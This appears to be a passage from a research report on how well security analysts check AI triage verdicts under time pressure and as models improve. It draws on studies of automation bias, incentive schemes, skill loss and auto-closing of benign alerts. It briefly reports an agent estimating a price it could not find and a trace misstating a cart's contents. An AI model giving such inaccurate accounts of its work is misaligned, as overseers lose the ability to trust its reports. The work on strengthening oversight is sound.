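Extra time did not help participants reject the AI's natural errors. Of the 36 predictions they saw, 21 (58.3%) were right. Eight of the 15 wrong predictions were planted errors, so the other seven were among the 28 unaltered predictions. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the unaltered predictions, or about three, whatever the time limit. Even if every one of those disagreements was justified, they rejected at most 40% of the natural errors. More time apparently helps people reject errors they can recognize, but they may not be able to recognize many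 of a triage model's errors.

The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, which encouraged them to follow it. Each person saw only two planted errors per time limit, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the increase in the rejection rate is 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used longer puzzles, in which participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying written rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Hurried participants saw a 60-second timer that turned red when it ran out, but they could keep working.

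In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles with no recommendation.

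| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Flawed advice accepted, more time | Flawed advice accepted, less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, 25 against 10 seconds | With the case | 33% | 52% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | With the puzzle | 51% | 56% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | With the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | After a first answer | 36% | 44% |
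| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Mixture | 50% | 44% |

The 18-point rise in the second experiment was statistically significant, but the five-point rise in the first was not. The design may explain the difference. In the first experiment, people who had worked under the timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, so they were still rushing during the shifts meant to be unhurried. If SOC analysts behave the same way, they may not return to careful checking on a quiet afternoon after a busy morning.

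The 59% is a poor estimate of the share of wrong verdicts that a hurried analyst would approve, because half of the flawed recommendations named a medicine that did work, and accepting one of those is a tolerable shortcut. Closing a real attack as harmless is not partly correct in the same way. In this task, the timer also cut the time taken by people who saw the advice with the puzzle from 76 seconds to 41, while their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Hurried people without any advice scored 0.51.

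Some people rely heavily on advice whether or not they are in a hurry. Swaroop and colleagues divided the participants in their second experiment into two halves by how often they accepted flawed advice. Those who accepted it often in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, whether they worked with the timer or without it. Each person worked under only one condition, so the result does not show that someone who relied heavily on advice would have done the same at a different pace. The first experiment, in which everyone worked under both conditions, gives mixed evidence. Behavior in the first two shifts predicted behavior in the last two, but behavior in a first shift without the timer did not predict behavior in the other three.

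If the trait is real, a longer time allowance will do little for the analysts who most need to check. Asking them for their own judgment before showing them the AI's may help more. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles done under time pressure, the heavy reliers scored 55% when they saw the recommendation at the start and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first takes longer, though. In the second experiment, people under time pressure took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 seconds when the advice came with the puzzle.

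Other evidence suggests that time pressure does not always increase reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Less time to form that first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and less time to revise it usually made them rely on the AI less. A plausible reason is that people who run out of time keep the answer already in place, which is the AI's if its verdict comes first and their own if they answer first. Most triage products, including Elastic's and Stellar Cyber's, show the verdict first, so they more closely resemble the experiments in which time pressure increased reliance.

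*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants did a task from professional pathology, assessing tissue samples with AI advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, their alignment with the advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence in their own estimates hardly changed. The measure covers both good and bad advice, so the increase may include some sensible reliance.

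Naito cites similar evidence from research on patent examiners, whose promotions cut the hours they get for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. No AI was involved, but granting a patent without a full search is much like approving a benign verdict without fully checking it.

Of these studies, only the Microsoft trial tested working SOC analysts, but it rewarded speed in all three groups, so it can't separate the effect of hurry from the effect of the verdicts. Lyell's prescribing experiment tested the effect of an interruption, not a shortage of time.

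### Why checking an investigation can take as long as doing it

The capacity calculation depends heavily on L, the time one check takes. An agent that writes out its reasoning should reduce L, but how much depends on what the analyst has to verify.

Suppose an agent judges a login from an unfamiliar country harmless because the account's owner often uses a network relay there. The analyst can confirm in seconds that the relay appears in the cited records. But a thief with the password might have used the same relay. To rule that out, the analyst has to look for traces the agent may not have searched for, such as a new rule that forwards the owner's mail, other accounts signing in from the same address, or an unusual download an hour later. Those searches make up most of the original investigation. A malicious verdict is often quicker to check, because one confirmed fact, such as mail forwarded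 to an unknown address, can justify escalating the alert.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up and completes tasks in a web browser. The agent records its planned steps, actions, summaries and screenshots in a log called a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

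In the first study, participants had the agent run three tasks at the same time and reviewed the results. Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 gave a wrong result. One task asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

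The second study gave participants finished answers with one of three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The result is still a reason for caution about Microsoft's triage agent, which shows analysts a graph of its steps. Those steps can look sensible even when one of them is a search that missed the evidence.

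Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. They made 37 of 48 judgments correctly with the new interface (77%) and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace (73%). The researchers found no meaningful gain in accuracy.

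The breakdown of the 48 judgments can be calculated from the published confidence averages. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface produced two more correct judgments because participants rejected fewer right answers, so it did not help them catch more wrong answers.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 11 such judgments for each interface. The new interface may have contributed to it directly. The researchers prepared its check marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete appeared with a green check mark.

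Participants had a soft limit of five minutes to check each answer and took nearly four with either interface. Those who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, 41 seconds less than with the old one. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may help explain why results were similar with both interfaces. Several said they would not go to that effort in everyday use. One said of checking a trace, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

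The studies show that people often redo the work when they check it carefully. They do not show that checking an investigation takes as long as doing one, because the tasks were web searches and the researchers did not measure how long a person would take to complete them without the agent. If SOC analysts also redo the work when they check it, a better explanation may not turn a 30-minute investigation into a five-minute check.

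### What practitioners report

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers, security chiefs and specialists who test defenses by attacking them. Participants rated the impact and likelihood of five risks of language models. One was over-reliance, meaning a dependence on the model's output that weakens human oversight. It received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, ahead of hallucination (invented or inaccurate output), mainly because it could let an attack through.

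Participants listed time pressure among the causes, along with lack of expertise, fatigue, and habits that form as people get used to a tool. They said heavy workloads lead analysts to accept the model's output as a shortcut, and a few admitted they did not always verify it. Many also valued language models most under time pressure, for example to make sense of logs from an unfamiliar device. Analysts are therefore least likely to check the tool's output in the same conditions that make it useful.

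A majority wanted models to lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to people, which would lengthen the queue. If analysts received 40 more alerts a day and took five minutes to check each one, they would need another 200 minutes, twice the time the analyst in the opening example has.

ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) suggests that checking already takes more time. In May 2026, ISC2, a membership and certification body for the profession, surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. Over the previous year, 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said they had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output.

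Spending more total time on validation does not necessarily mean checking each output more closely. If the number of AI outputs triples and validation time rises by half, each output gets half as much time. ISC2 asked about total time, so its figures could reflect either more or less scrutiny of each output. The respondents also worked across the whole profession, not only in SOCs.

Checking seems to be a burden for many respondents to ISC2's survey. Among those who said AI had increased their stress, 74% spent more time on validation, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. ISC2 also found that 24% were often or very often expected to act on AI security output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it, and another 40% were sometimes expected to. An analyst in that position has little basis for rejecting a wrong verdict, even with plenty of time.

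ISC2 also reports that 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organizations. The figure comes from a question about who is held accountable in such cases, and it counts everyone who chose any answer other than not having encountered the situation. It may therefore include people who were describing their employer's policy. It also doesn't measure frequency, so a person who saw one bad outcome in a year counts the same as a person who sees one every day.

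Surveys and interviews cannot show how often wrong verdicts get through, because analysts rarely know they are approving one and a missed attack may never be discovered. A survey of participants in the Magentic-UI study would have favored the new interface, which raised their confidence, even though they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, the same number as before. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine likewise described a stricter standard afterward than the one they had applied.

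Social pressure also makes checking harder to measure. Thurner and colleagues caution that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate a model's output, and that people with a particular interest in language models may have been more likely to volunteer. Still, in a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by ISC2, 66% of employees in general said they had relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. This is evidence that unchecked use is common, but it doesn't show how often people catch wrong output.

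Measuring how time pressure affects checking in a SOC would take an experiment that gives working analysts known wrong verdicts and different amounts of time. Thurner and colleagues propose a similar study as future work, comparing senior and junior analysts who triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. As they describe it, all the analysts would be under time pressure and only some would see the model's output, so the study would also need a group that isn't hurried. Suppose unhurried analysts accept 46% of wrong benign verdicts, as in the Microsoft trial, and hurried ones accept 60%. If each analyst saw one such verdict, the experiment would need about 195 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Microsoft trial had 167 in total. Showing each analyst several wrong verdicts would reduce the number needed, but the analysts might then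 notice that the model is often wrong and check more than they would at work.

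## Why checking weakens as the model becomes more accurate

Even an analyst with plenty of time may skip checks if the model is rarely wrong. Suppose they fully check 20 verdicts a shift. If the model is wrong once in 20 verdicts, they will come across about one mistake per shift. If it is wrong once in 2,000, they will wait an average of 100 shifts for one, and they may well have stopped checking by then.

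A more accurate model changes how much a check is worth, what reviewers gain by making it, what they expect to find and how much skill they bring to it. Any of these changes can lower the catch rate. Missed attacks won't necessarily increase, though, because the model also makes fewer mistakes.

### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

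p × c × L > k

Suppose a five-minute check costs $5 of an analyst's time and exposes 80% of wrong verdicts, and each wrong verdict that gets through costs $1,000 on average. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves $40 on average. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, each check saves $4, which is less than the check costs. The break-even error rate is k/(c × L), where k is the cost of the check, c is the share of wrong verdicts it exposes, and L is the loss when a wrong verdict gets through. With these numbers, it is 0.625%.

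A missed attack can cost far more than $1,000. If it costs $50,000, a five-minute check pays for itself as long as the model is wrong more than once in 8,000 verdicts, and a 30-minute check does as long as the model is wrong more than about once in 1,300.

The rule depends on the error rate for the kind of verdict under review. In the ALERT-BENCH test, where 18% of the alerts came from an attack, 8.2% of GPT-4.1's benign verdicts were wrong. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and the model still missed 40% of attack alerts, about one benign verdict in 2,500 would be wrong. A five-minute check of a benign verdict would then pay only if missing an attack alert cost more than about $15,600. The loss from a missed alert may also be smaller than it seems, since another alert may reveal the intruder.

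An analyst deciding whether to check a verdict weighs the same quantities as their employer but bears different losses. Suppose a check takes effort worth $5 to either of them and catches 80% of wrong verdicts. A missed attack costs the employer $50,000. The analyst gets a reprimand they would pay $500 to avoid, but only if someone traces the mistake to them, which happens one time in four, so their average loss is $125. The check is worthwhile to the analyst only while the error rate is above 5%, but it is worthwhile to the employer until the rate drops below 0.0125%. As models improve, the error rates for more of a security operations center's verdicts fall between those two thresholds.

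*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents an economic model in which a worker's effort shrinks as the AI improves and reaches zero above a threshold. In one version, effort drops suddenly to zero when the AI's reliability reaches (β − γ)/β, where β is how much effort adds to output and γ is the burden of that effort on the worker. With β at 20 and γ at 1, the worker stops at 95% reliability. The rule for a check would give the same threshold if effort helped only when the AI fails, because the expected benefit of effort would be 5% of 20, or 1, which equals its burden. While the AI is still unreliable, the lost effort can reduce output by more than the AI adds.

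### Paying people to check

An employer could try to use pay to keep reviewers checking carefully, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that this becomes harder as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a partly AI-written summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company may rationally respond by delaying a better model, choosing a less reliable one, or dropping the reviewers and accepting occasional failures.

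Suppose a full check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and always finds the right answer, and the company pays a bonus of B dollars for each correct final verdict. If the model's error rate is p, a reviewer who approves without looking earns (1 − p)B on average. A reviewer who checks always earns the bonus, which leaves B − 1 after subtracting the effort. Checking is worthwhile only if B − 1 is at least (1 − p)B, so B must be at least 1/p. The minimum bonus rises from $20 at an error rate of 5% to $200 at 0.5%.

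The company pays that bonus for every right verdict, and nearly all of them would have been right without a check. For a queue of 400 verdicts, the company pays $8,000 to prevent 20 errors if the model's error rate is 5%, and $80,000 to prevent two if the rate is 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that the company always learns which verdicts were wrong. If it discovers only one wrong approval in ten, a reviewer who skips the check forfeits the bonus a tenth as often, so the bonus has to be ten times as large. A SOC seldom discovers wrong benign verdicts, so this problem would be severe there.

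Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises in a straight line with accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the average payment must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the company wants. Under any pay rule that uses only whether the final answers were right, including thresholds, spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers, the average payment to such a reviewer must still be at least C × log(1/p). Both minimums grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

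The proof starts from the accuracy of the final answers, 1 − p + pq, where p is the chance that the AI is wrong and q is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error. The reviewer's effort changes only q, so the accuracy gained by trying harder shrinks in proportion to p. To keep the reviewer trying, the reward for an extra point of accuracy has to rise in proportion to 1/p. Adding up those rewards as accuracy approaches 100% gives the logarithm.

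The general bound grows only logarithmically, so when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, C/p rises tenfold but the bound rises by only 77%. The derivation also requires a single pay rule to keep reviewers working at every error rate. A company that knows its model's error rate can pay less by judging verdicts in batches. If the rate is 0.5%, for example, the company could pay $316 for a batch of 200 verdicts, but only if all 200 are right. A reviewer who checks nothing has a 37% chance of being paid, worth about $116. A reviewer who checks everything receives $316 for $200 of effort, which is also a gain of $116. If the payment is slightly above $316, checking is the better choice, and the company pays about $1.58 per verdict instead of $200.

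Batches only postpone the problem. At an error rate of 0.05%, most batches of 200 verdicts contain no error, and the payment has to rise to $10.51 per verdict. The company must also find out whether every verdict in the batch was right, which could mean reinvestigating all of them.

Another option is to pay reviewers a bounty for each model error they correct. The proof doesn't cover this because the payment depends on whether the model was wrong, as well as on whether the final answer was right. The bounty has to be at least $1/p, but the company pays it only on the share p of verdicts that are wrong, so the minimum bounty costs an average of $1 per verdict at any error rate. However, at an error rate of 0.05%, a reviewer would make an average of 2,000 checks for each $2,000 payment. Reviewers who dislike that risk would want a larger bounty, and the company would need to penalize those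 who reject verdicts at random in the hope of a bounty.

Yin and colleagues propose making such payments more frequent. The company plants wrong AI answers in the queue and pays reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The planted answers are called sentinel tasks in their proposal, and a SOC would call them seeded errors. If a share ρ of the verdicts are planted errors and the bonus is b, a check earns ρ × b on average, whatever the model's own error rate. If a check costs $1 and one in every 20 verdicts is a planted error, the bonus has to be $20 to cover that cost, and it stays at $20 as the model improves.

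| Model's error rate | Bonus for each right verdict | Bonus for a batch of 200 right verdicts, per verdict | Bonus for planted errors (5% of the queue), average per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $1.00 | $1 |
| 0.5% | $200 | $1.58 | $1 |
| 0.05% | $2,000 | $10.51 | $1 |

The last column leaves out the work of making the planted errors and the time reviewers spend on them. Adding 20 planted errors to a queue of 400 alerts would mean another 100 minutes of review at five minutes each, which is all the time the hurried analyst in the earlier example had for checking.

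The scheme also depends on reviewers being unable to recognize the planted errors. A reviewer's incentive to check an ordinary alert is the bonus multiplied by the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the alert is a test. If planted errors are easy to spot, and the reviewer puts that chance at 0.5% for an alert that looks normal, a $20 bonus is worth ten cents and the reviewer skips the check. Yin and colleagues therefore favor reusing the model's real mistakes. They consider recognizable planted errors less harmful where finding an error takes much more work than fixing it, provided that the reviewer still has to do that work to find the planted ones. Triage meets the first condition, since correcting a verdict takes a click or two.

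They tested the scheme on opinion-survey and protein data, but calculated the reviewers' effort from their own formulas. The reported savings, about 80% and 70% of the budget, so depend on people responding to bonuses as the theory assumes. Reviewers in these models care only about money and effort. Working analysts mostly earn salaries, and many care about doing the job properly, which would lower the payment needed. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but cites no measurement of this.

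Its more practical advice is to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose a model makes eight errors in 400 verdicts. If the errors could be anywhere, the error rate is 2%, and the bonus for a right answer has to be $50 to motivate checking, which comes to $20,000 for all 400 verdicts. If all eight errors fall among 40 alerts of a known type, the error rate for those alerts is 20%, and a $5 bonus on each costs $200 in total. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases. A SOC can use this approach only if it knows where the errors are likely to be, and it doesn't know that for unknown attack methods.

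### What reviewers come to expect

Rarity alone also hurts detection, since people who are trying to find something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are scarce.

Reviewers also come to trust a tool after a run of right answers. Dratsch and colleagues designed their mammography experiment so that the first ten suggestions were right. The wrong suggestions that followed misled moderately experienced radiologists almost as badly as beginners. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the moderately experienced group rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 24.8% when they were wrong. Only the very experienced group did noticeably better.

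Ten correct suggestions in a row were weak evidence that the tool was reliable. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was in the test cases, gets ten in a row right about 3% of the time, and a run of ten can't reliably rule out an error rate as high as 25%. Every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so without a comparison group that saw an error early, the experiment can't show how much of their deference the run caused.

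*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag cancers, which is closer to a wrong benign verdict. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the median reader found 71% of the cancers alone and 39% with the AI. The group was small, and the test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, but the study included an unaided baseline, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked for their trust-building cases.

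SOC analysts' trust in a model is likely to grow faster than the model improves, because they learn its error rate only from the errors they notice. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of verdicts and analysts catch 80% of the errors, so they see errors in 4% of verdicts. If the error rate falls to 2% and the catch rate to 30%, they see errors in 0.6% of verdicts. The actual error rate has fallen by a factor of 2.5, but the rate analysts see has fallen by a factor of nearly 7, which gives them a reason to check even less.

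Users can also fail to notice that a tool is poor. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians could not have worked out that rate from seeing its alerts one patient at a time.

Some interventions can make people more skeptical. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling them beforehand that the system could make errors led them to check its output more thoroughly, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. The paper also cites process-control experiments in which people who had seen the aid fail during training relied on it less afterward. Analysts with a very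 accurate model would rarely see it fail, so their team would have to stage such failures.

Instruction has limits, as the 1999 flight simulations and later studies showed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 44 physicians reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

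### Skill and attention

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice the work and follow what is going on, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. In triage, if a model handles every easy alert, analysts are left with the hard ones and lose the easy ones they learned on.

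The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Nineteen experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their centers introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study had no comparison group of centers without the tool, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to tell whether the loss lasts.

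That study doesn't connect skill to the tool's accuracy. *The Institutional Window* (2026) does so with a theoretical model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. In the model, a person gains skill by working on cases where the AI fails and loses skill on cases they leave to it. To hold skill constant, they must work through at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of all cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, that share is 67% when the AI fails on 5% of cases and 95% when it fails on 0.5%. A more accurate AI therefore saves people less work if they are to keep their skill.

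This result assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* relaxes that assumption and finds that the paradox persists unless checking a right answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure, though the effect becomes much smaller. If checking a right answer teaches half as much, the required share rises only from 16.0% when the AI fails on 5% of cases to 16.6% when it fails on 0.5%. These smaller figures are probably closer to triage, because an analyst who investigates an alert and finds it harmless has still practiced searching logs. They apply only if the analyst investigates, since clicking approve teaches nothing.

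The evidence on AI agents is mostly about attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, collects findings on people who supervise agents that write code or carry out long tasks. Users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. They lose touch with the code and then struggle to find even simple faults in it.

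Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are arguing for a position, and their evidence supports a narrower claim, since much of it comes from self-reports, interviews and studies of writing or learning with AI. They are persuasive that beginners may never acquire the skill that reviewing requires. They also warn that weak oversight can feed back into training. Elastic's use of closed cases as precedents has a similar weakness, even without training.

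### Recruiters with better and worse AI

None of this shows that improving a model, with all else equal, makes people catch fewer errors. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, is the best-known attempt to test that. In a field experiment, he hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and had each decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international OECD test of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had scored.

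Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or none, and told them how accurate theirs was. They judged four applicants without AI and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The analysis uses the remaining 32 applicants, for whom they got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

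| | No AI | Worse AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants judged correctly | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Time per application | 20.2 seconds | 30.2 seconds | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed their AI less often (53% of the time versus 74%), but the number of sections they opened in each application did not differ significantly.

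The result on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the ten-point score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it, recruiters with the worse AI scored higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after Dell'Acqua also adjusted for experience and early accuracy). Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures. The advantage came mainly from recruiters with more hiring experience, who outperformed less experienced recruiters when using the worse AI but underperformed them when using the better one.

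Dell'Acqua also built a theoretical model of why a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter either makes an effort and always decides correctly, or follows the AI without effort. Errors occur only when the AI is between useless and perfect, because recruiters always make the effort if it is useless and can safely follow it if it is perfect. This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort guarantees a correct decision, but the real recruiters were wrong on more than a quarter of applicants when working alone.

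In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson. Recruiters using an AI that was right 85% of the time would have scored about ten points higher if they had left its answers alone. He also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have affected how hard they worked, in which case a company could keep people alert by describing a good model more modestly. Collins doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but he is more confident about the differences in time and effort. The paper on the experiment was still unpublished when he wrote in December 2024.

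In the working paper, recruiters with the high-quality AI were about two points more accurate than recruiters without AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. Collins quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that overstates the result, saying that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters caught the AI's errors, but we can estimate it from the averages. If recruiters followed the better AI 74% of the time and ended up 74.4% correct, they overrode about half of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones. The same arithmetic for the worse AI gives 95% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones. Taken at face value, the share of errors caught nearly halved when the AI improved. But people who were right 72% of the time alone could hardly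 have spotted 95% of an AI's mistakes, so the published measure of "following" probably isn't plain agreement. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time when they believe the AI is better, but it doesn't reliably show how many errors they catch.

### When a better model can make the whole system worse

A more accurate model may leave a SOC better off even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, unless that share falls too far. The share of verdicts still wrong after review is p × (1 − c), where p is the model's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a model is wrong on 5% of verdicts and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1% of verdicts remain wrong. Suppose a new model is wrong on only 2%, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 30% of its errors. Then 1.4% remain wrong, which is worse than before. Reviewers would have to catch more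 than half of the new model's errors for it to be an improvement.

To match the old result of 1%, reviewers of the new model have to catch at least 1 − 1%/p of its errors:

| New model's error rate | Catch rate needed to let through no more than before |
|---|---|
| 4% | 75% |
| 3% | 67% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 33% |
| 1% or lower | 0% |

If a model gets less than 1% of verdicts wrong, the system can't do worse than the old arrangement, even if reviewers approve everything. Better AI can therefore make the whole system worse only when the model's error rate is in a middle range, here between 1% and 5%.

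The width of that range depends on what share of errors reviewers caught with the old model. If they caught 80%, a new model is sure to let fewer errors through only if it cuts the error rate by more than 80%, since reviewers might stop checking altogether. In the Microsoft trial, analysts caught 54% of the wrong benign verdicts, so a model that cut the number of such errors by more than 54% would be an improvement even if nobody checked it. Where reviewers were already approving nearly everything, almost any gain in accuracy reduces the errors that get through.

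The calculation treats all errors alike. A new model might cut the total error rate from 5% to 0.9% by eliminating false alarms, yet miss more attacks. A SOC should therefore repeat the calculation for wrong benign verdicts alone.

It also assumes that the number of verdicts stays the same. An unreviewed model that is wrong on 0.5% of verdicts loses its advantage over the old arrangement once the SOC sends it twice as many alerts, although some of the extra errors will be on attacks that nobody would have looked at before.

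Expecting fewer final errors from a more accurate model also assumes that reviewers add none of their own. If the new model is wrong on 0.5% of alerts, and reviewers catch none of those errors and overturn 1% of its correct verdicts, the final error rate is 1.5%, which is higher than before. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did add errors. With the better AI, they let through roughly half of its errors (about 7% of all decisions) and overrode it when it was right in another 18% of decisions. The harm is more limited in triage, because an analyst who rejects a correct benign verdict usually causes only an unnecessary investigation.

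The assumption that nobody chooses the inputs fits security least. An error rate measured on ordinary alerts is an average, and an intruder needs only one kind of activity that the model judges harmless. Canale's simulated attacker more than doubled its success rate by rewording its cover story and trying again. Once an intruder finds a disguise that works, the model is wrong on that activity nearly every time, so the share of attempts that gets through is about the share of errors that reviewers miss. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would stop most of these attempts, unless the disguise fools them too, while reviewers who have stopped checking would stop none. A SOC with a 0.5% model error rate and inattentive reviewers could therefore be less protected against a determined attacker than one with a 5% error rate and attentive reviewers, even though it lets through fewer errors on an ordinary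 day.

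## Whether people should stop reviewing benign verdicts

Microsoft's triage agent already closes the reported emails it judges harmless, and no analyst has to look at them. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign protocol" and argues from the Microsoft trial that it is the best balance between productivity and protection. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Analysts who see a benign verdict mostly agree with it, even when it is wrong.
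2. Their review of benign verdicts therefore catches few attacks.
3. The review takes time that they could spend on alerts the model calls malicious.
4. So the software should close the alerts it judges benign, and analysts should review only the rest.

The premise about time is the strongest. At the pace of the trial, analysts who saw the verdicts needed about 36 minutes for the 20 emails marked benign and caught an average of 0.54 attacks among them, or one per 67 minutes. They needed roughly 14 minutes for the five emails marked malicious and caught 3.5 attacks, or one per four minutes. Analysts short of time should therefore start with the malicious verdicts, but this is a reason to skip the benign ones only if they have more useful work for the remaining time.

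The time people would save by not reviewing benign verdicts varies a great deal. Help Net Security reported that in Stellar Cyber's customer trials, the software closed 8,047 alerts as false positives in 124 days, about 65 a day across all the customers. Reviewing every one would have taken about an hour a day at one minute each, or four people working full time at 30 minutes each.

Auto-closure also loses no human review on alerts that nobody would have reviewed. Respondents to Vectra AI's survey left 63% of their alerts unaddressed. An article in The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that about 60% of alerts go unreviewed, whether a company runs its own SOC or hires one. The article presents a report by Intezer, which sells AI triage, so the figure helps Intezer market its product, but it is close to Vectra AI's.

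### How little does the review catch?

Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict still caught 54% of the attacks. If the model finds 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, a SOC that closes every benign verdict without review catches 70% of attacks. Reviewing the benign verdicts as well raises that to 81%.

Bono reports the 70% but compares it with the 79% caught by analysts working without AI. After adjusting for experience, he found a four-point difference with a p-value of 0.497, and he concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs". But those figures correspond to a 95% interval from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better with AI. Bono wanted to know whether recall would stay within three points of the manual baseline, and the result is too imprecise to show whether it did.

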